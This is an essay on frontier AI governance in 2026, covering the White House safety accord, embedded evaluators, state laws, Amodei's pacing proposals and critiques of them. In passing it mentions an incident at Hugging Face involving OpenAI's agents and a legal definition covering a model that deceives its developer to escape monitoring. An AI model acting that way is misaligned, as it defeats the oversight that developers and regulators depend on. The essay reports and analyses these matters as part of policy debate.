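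President Trump chose an agreement that was not backed by law. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company would monitor its frontier models for dangerous abilities and misalignment during training and use. An internal team and then an independent outsider would check that the monitoring worked, and a committee of independent board members would receive all the reports and make sure the problems were fixed.

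This structure is sensible, and banks use something like it. The last two layers matter most for incentives, because bad news reaches people through them who don't depend on a product manager for promotion. But the accord created no new legal requirements and contained no commitment to slow down. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies should police themselves.

The people who signed it disagreed about how much they had achieved. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as a success and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility", according to Basu. The same day, OpenAI announced products meant to make its AI more persistent and independent, including a personal assistant.

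The accord allowed for a future law based on its measures, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The president's approval may not protect those meetings from antitrust suits. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not defend a price-fixing scheme by arguing that officials had knowingly gone along with it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees the kind of access its own staff have and compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) allows the company to demand narrow redactions in their reports but not to veto them. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture among Anthropic's embedded evaluators. In November, OpenAI announced agreements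 with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The four groups publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

METR has already made Anthropic's reporting more accurate. It concluded that the company's August risk report had understated how much the company's progress was speeding up. Outsiders could not have learned this from the report alone, though Anthropic's redactions still limit what they can check.

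The comparison with bank examiners overstates the evaluators' power, as Dave Karpf, who studies the internet and politics, points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He argues that bank supervision works only because the government requires it and can impose severe fines. An examiner works for a regulator and can't be asked to leave by the bank, whereas an AI company that has invited evaluators in voluntarily can end the arrangement.

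Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn as much, the money may come from people who have invested in Anthropic. If they earn a fifth as much, the good ones will eventually apply for a job there. He compares this to Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned large consulting fees from it. The Gujarat experiment suggests that a public body could solve part of this problem by collecting a fee from every developer, using it to pay the evaluators well, and assigning them to developers.

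An evaluator with legal powers may not use them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors at the Federal Reserve, about three times as many as similar banks. The supervisors had found serious weaknesses but didn't force the bank to fix them in time.

### What state law requires

California, New York and Illinois have made some of these remedies compulsory. California's SB 53 applies mainly to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue figure, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois law in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

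| Law | In force | Developers covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | January 2026 | Frontier developers, with most duties for those above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
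| SB 315 (Illinois) | Start of 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus an annual independent audit from 2028 |

These laws require developers to disclose risks and, in Illinois, to give auditors access. Neither duty limits how fast a company can train its next model.

California also punishes large developers that break their own published frameworks, so the state can enforce promises that were once voluntary. But because each company writes its own framework, a cautious lawyer might advise it to promise less. The law could therefore encourage the kind of weakening seen in February, when Anthropic dropped its policy's implied commitment to pause. Independent audits that check only whether a company has followed its framework would have the same problem.

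Much also depends on what counts as an incident. California's definition covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents hurt nobody at Hugging Face, so a similar incident would have to qualify under the second description, and a company's lawyers could dispute whether it does until after the 15-day reporting deadline has passed.

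The penalties are small. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company the law covers. Bad publicity would probably worry a company more than the fine.

### The November plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed five principles for federal legislation. Risk assessments would be required whenever a frontier model began training or internal use. Government or licensed private testers would examine the models and could block training as well as release. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. A developer would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. The government could hold back any model that reached a dangerous level of ability without a matching improvement in safety.

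Amodei also considered limiting the computing power that companies may use for AI research. According to CyberScoop, he preferred the fifth principle because it rewards safety work. A cap on computing power slows careful and careless companies equally. If a company can instead go ahead once its safeguards are good enough, its managers have a reason to put their best engineers on safeguards.

That works only if somebody can tell when safeguards are good enough. In June OpenAI published its own plan for governing frontier AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the plan gave far more detail on preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law, than on the measurements, thresholds and assessors that the rest of the plan depended on. Without good measurements, an agency would have to rely on the companies' own judgement or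 delay models more or less arbitrarily.

Amodei's position on state laws seems to have shifted between June and November. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would have let states regulate matters, such as child safety, that were outside the safety functions a federal law covered. In November he wrote that a federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. The later position gives Anthropic less protection from strict state laws.

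Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay on the same day proposing shared safety standards and evolving limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become.

### What a waiting period would do

Amodei suggested a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic will try a 14-day period, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security work.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was appalled. In September he had compared the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and had assumed that Amodei wanted to slow to about 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he revised that estimate to 85 and repeated that the driver ought to stop.

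He assumes, optimistically in his view, that getting from the start of rapid self-improvement to extremely capable AI will take six more generations of models. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, and waits of 60 to 90 days would add about a year to a year and a half. The actual delay would be shorter, since researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait.

However, a fixed wait that would do little now could matter a great deal if AI research sped up into an intelligence explosion, provided companies still obeyed the rule. If a new generation takes six months, an extra two weeks hardly matters. If AI could build its successor in a week, a 14-day wait would triple the time between generations. Even if training took no time, the same wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, and waits of 60 to 90 days would allow four to six.

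A company might avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps, so that no model is "significantly" more capable than the one before it. To prevent this, the law would have to require that each model be compared with the last one that went through a waiting period.

### Did anyone slow down?

By early December, Anthropic and OpenAI had both delayed some of their plans. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. It also held back the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the systems that detect misuse, and temporarily limited how its own staff could use one of those models. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the pretraining delay.

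Anthropic had also already moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The reassignments may matter more than the delay, because a company that postpones a project without reassigning the staff may simply be better prepared when it restarts.

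Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If METR is right that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, six weeks now brings about as much progress as three months did in 2025. But smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei wrote in a footnote that he expected it to recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time, as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026).

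Nobody has yet measured a slowdown in any developer's progress. METR's study at Anthropic ended in October, before the company announced the pretraining delay. Better evidence would be slower improvement on the same index over the next few months, without a matching speedup once the delay ended. OpenAI's September delay followed a security failure, so it may show only that the company stops when something has gone wrong.

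Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after the company went public. Investors may have been buying for other reasons, since rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption. Still, the rise is some evidence that a single company can delay a model without losing its investors. AI shares had fallen in September, when the leaders called for the whole industry to slow down.

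### Who gains from a slowdown?

Karpf mainly objects that Amodei wants the industry to design its own regulation. He believes Amodei is sincere, but thinks that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. He points out that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. Its share sale in November raised $81 billion, the most on record, and its new shareholders will expect a return. Karpf would rather the government enforce the rules it already has. He cites Lina Khan, the former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the agency could do much more to hold AI companies responsible for harm.

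Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That helps safety if it persuades a leading company to accept limits, but a rival in fourth place may object to keeping every company in its current position. The proposed rules differ in how much they favour the leader. A $20 million audit is a small expense for Anthropic but a large one for a start-up. A waiting period that applies only to companies at or near the frontier would instead hold back the leaders while the others caught up.

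Mowshowitz objects to the strategy behind the proposals, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". The idea is that Anthropic adopts good practices and rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. Amodei admits that this works best when Anthropic is in first place, and that staying there speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is therefore encouraging its rivals to race to superintelligence in exchange for getting them to copy safety practices he considers woefully inadequate, and he doesn't think that is a good trade.

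David Sacks objects that strict rules would help China. He told Amodei in August that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He argued that models would face long waits for approval and that America would be at a disadvantage because China "will not adopt the same constraints", according to Fortune (2026). If American models are 6 to 12 months ahead and Chinese developers carried on at the same speed, a 90-day wait that stopped all American progress would use up between a quarter and a half of the lead, and a few such waits would use up all of it.

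Amodei wants to slow China down too, through tighter export controls on chips, so that American developers have time to be careful. He also wants talks on safety. Mowshowitz agrees that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

Amodei's plan therefore combines institutional reform with the race framing. He rejects a complete halt partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that he said "we can win safely" at the White House in September. The Decoder found "Cold War logic" in his June essay, which treated cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies protecting themselves from autocracies.

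The two parts can support each other, since a secure lead reduces the disadvantage of a waiting period. This resembles Aschenbrenner's idea of using part of a lead for safety, except that Amodei wants the law to require companies to do so. The two parts conflict over the third step of the September plan. Amodei hopes China will agree to limit its AI development while America restricts China's supply of chips and America's most prominent advocate of caution insists that China must not develop advanced AI first.
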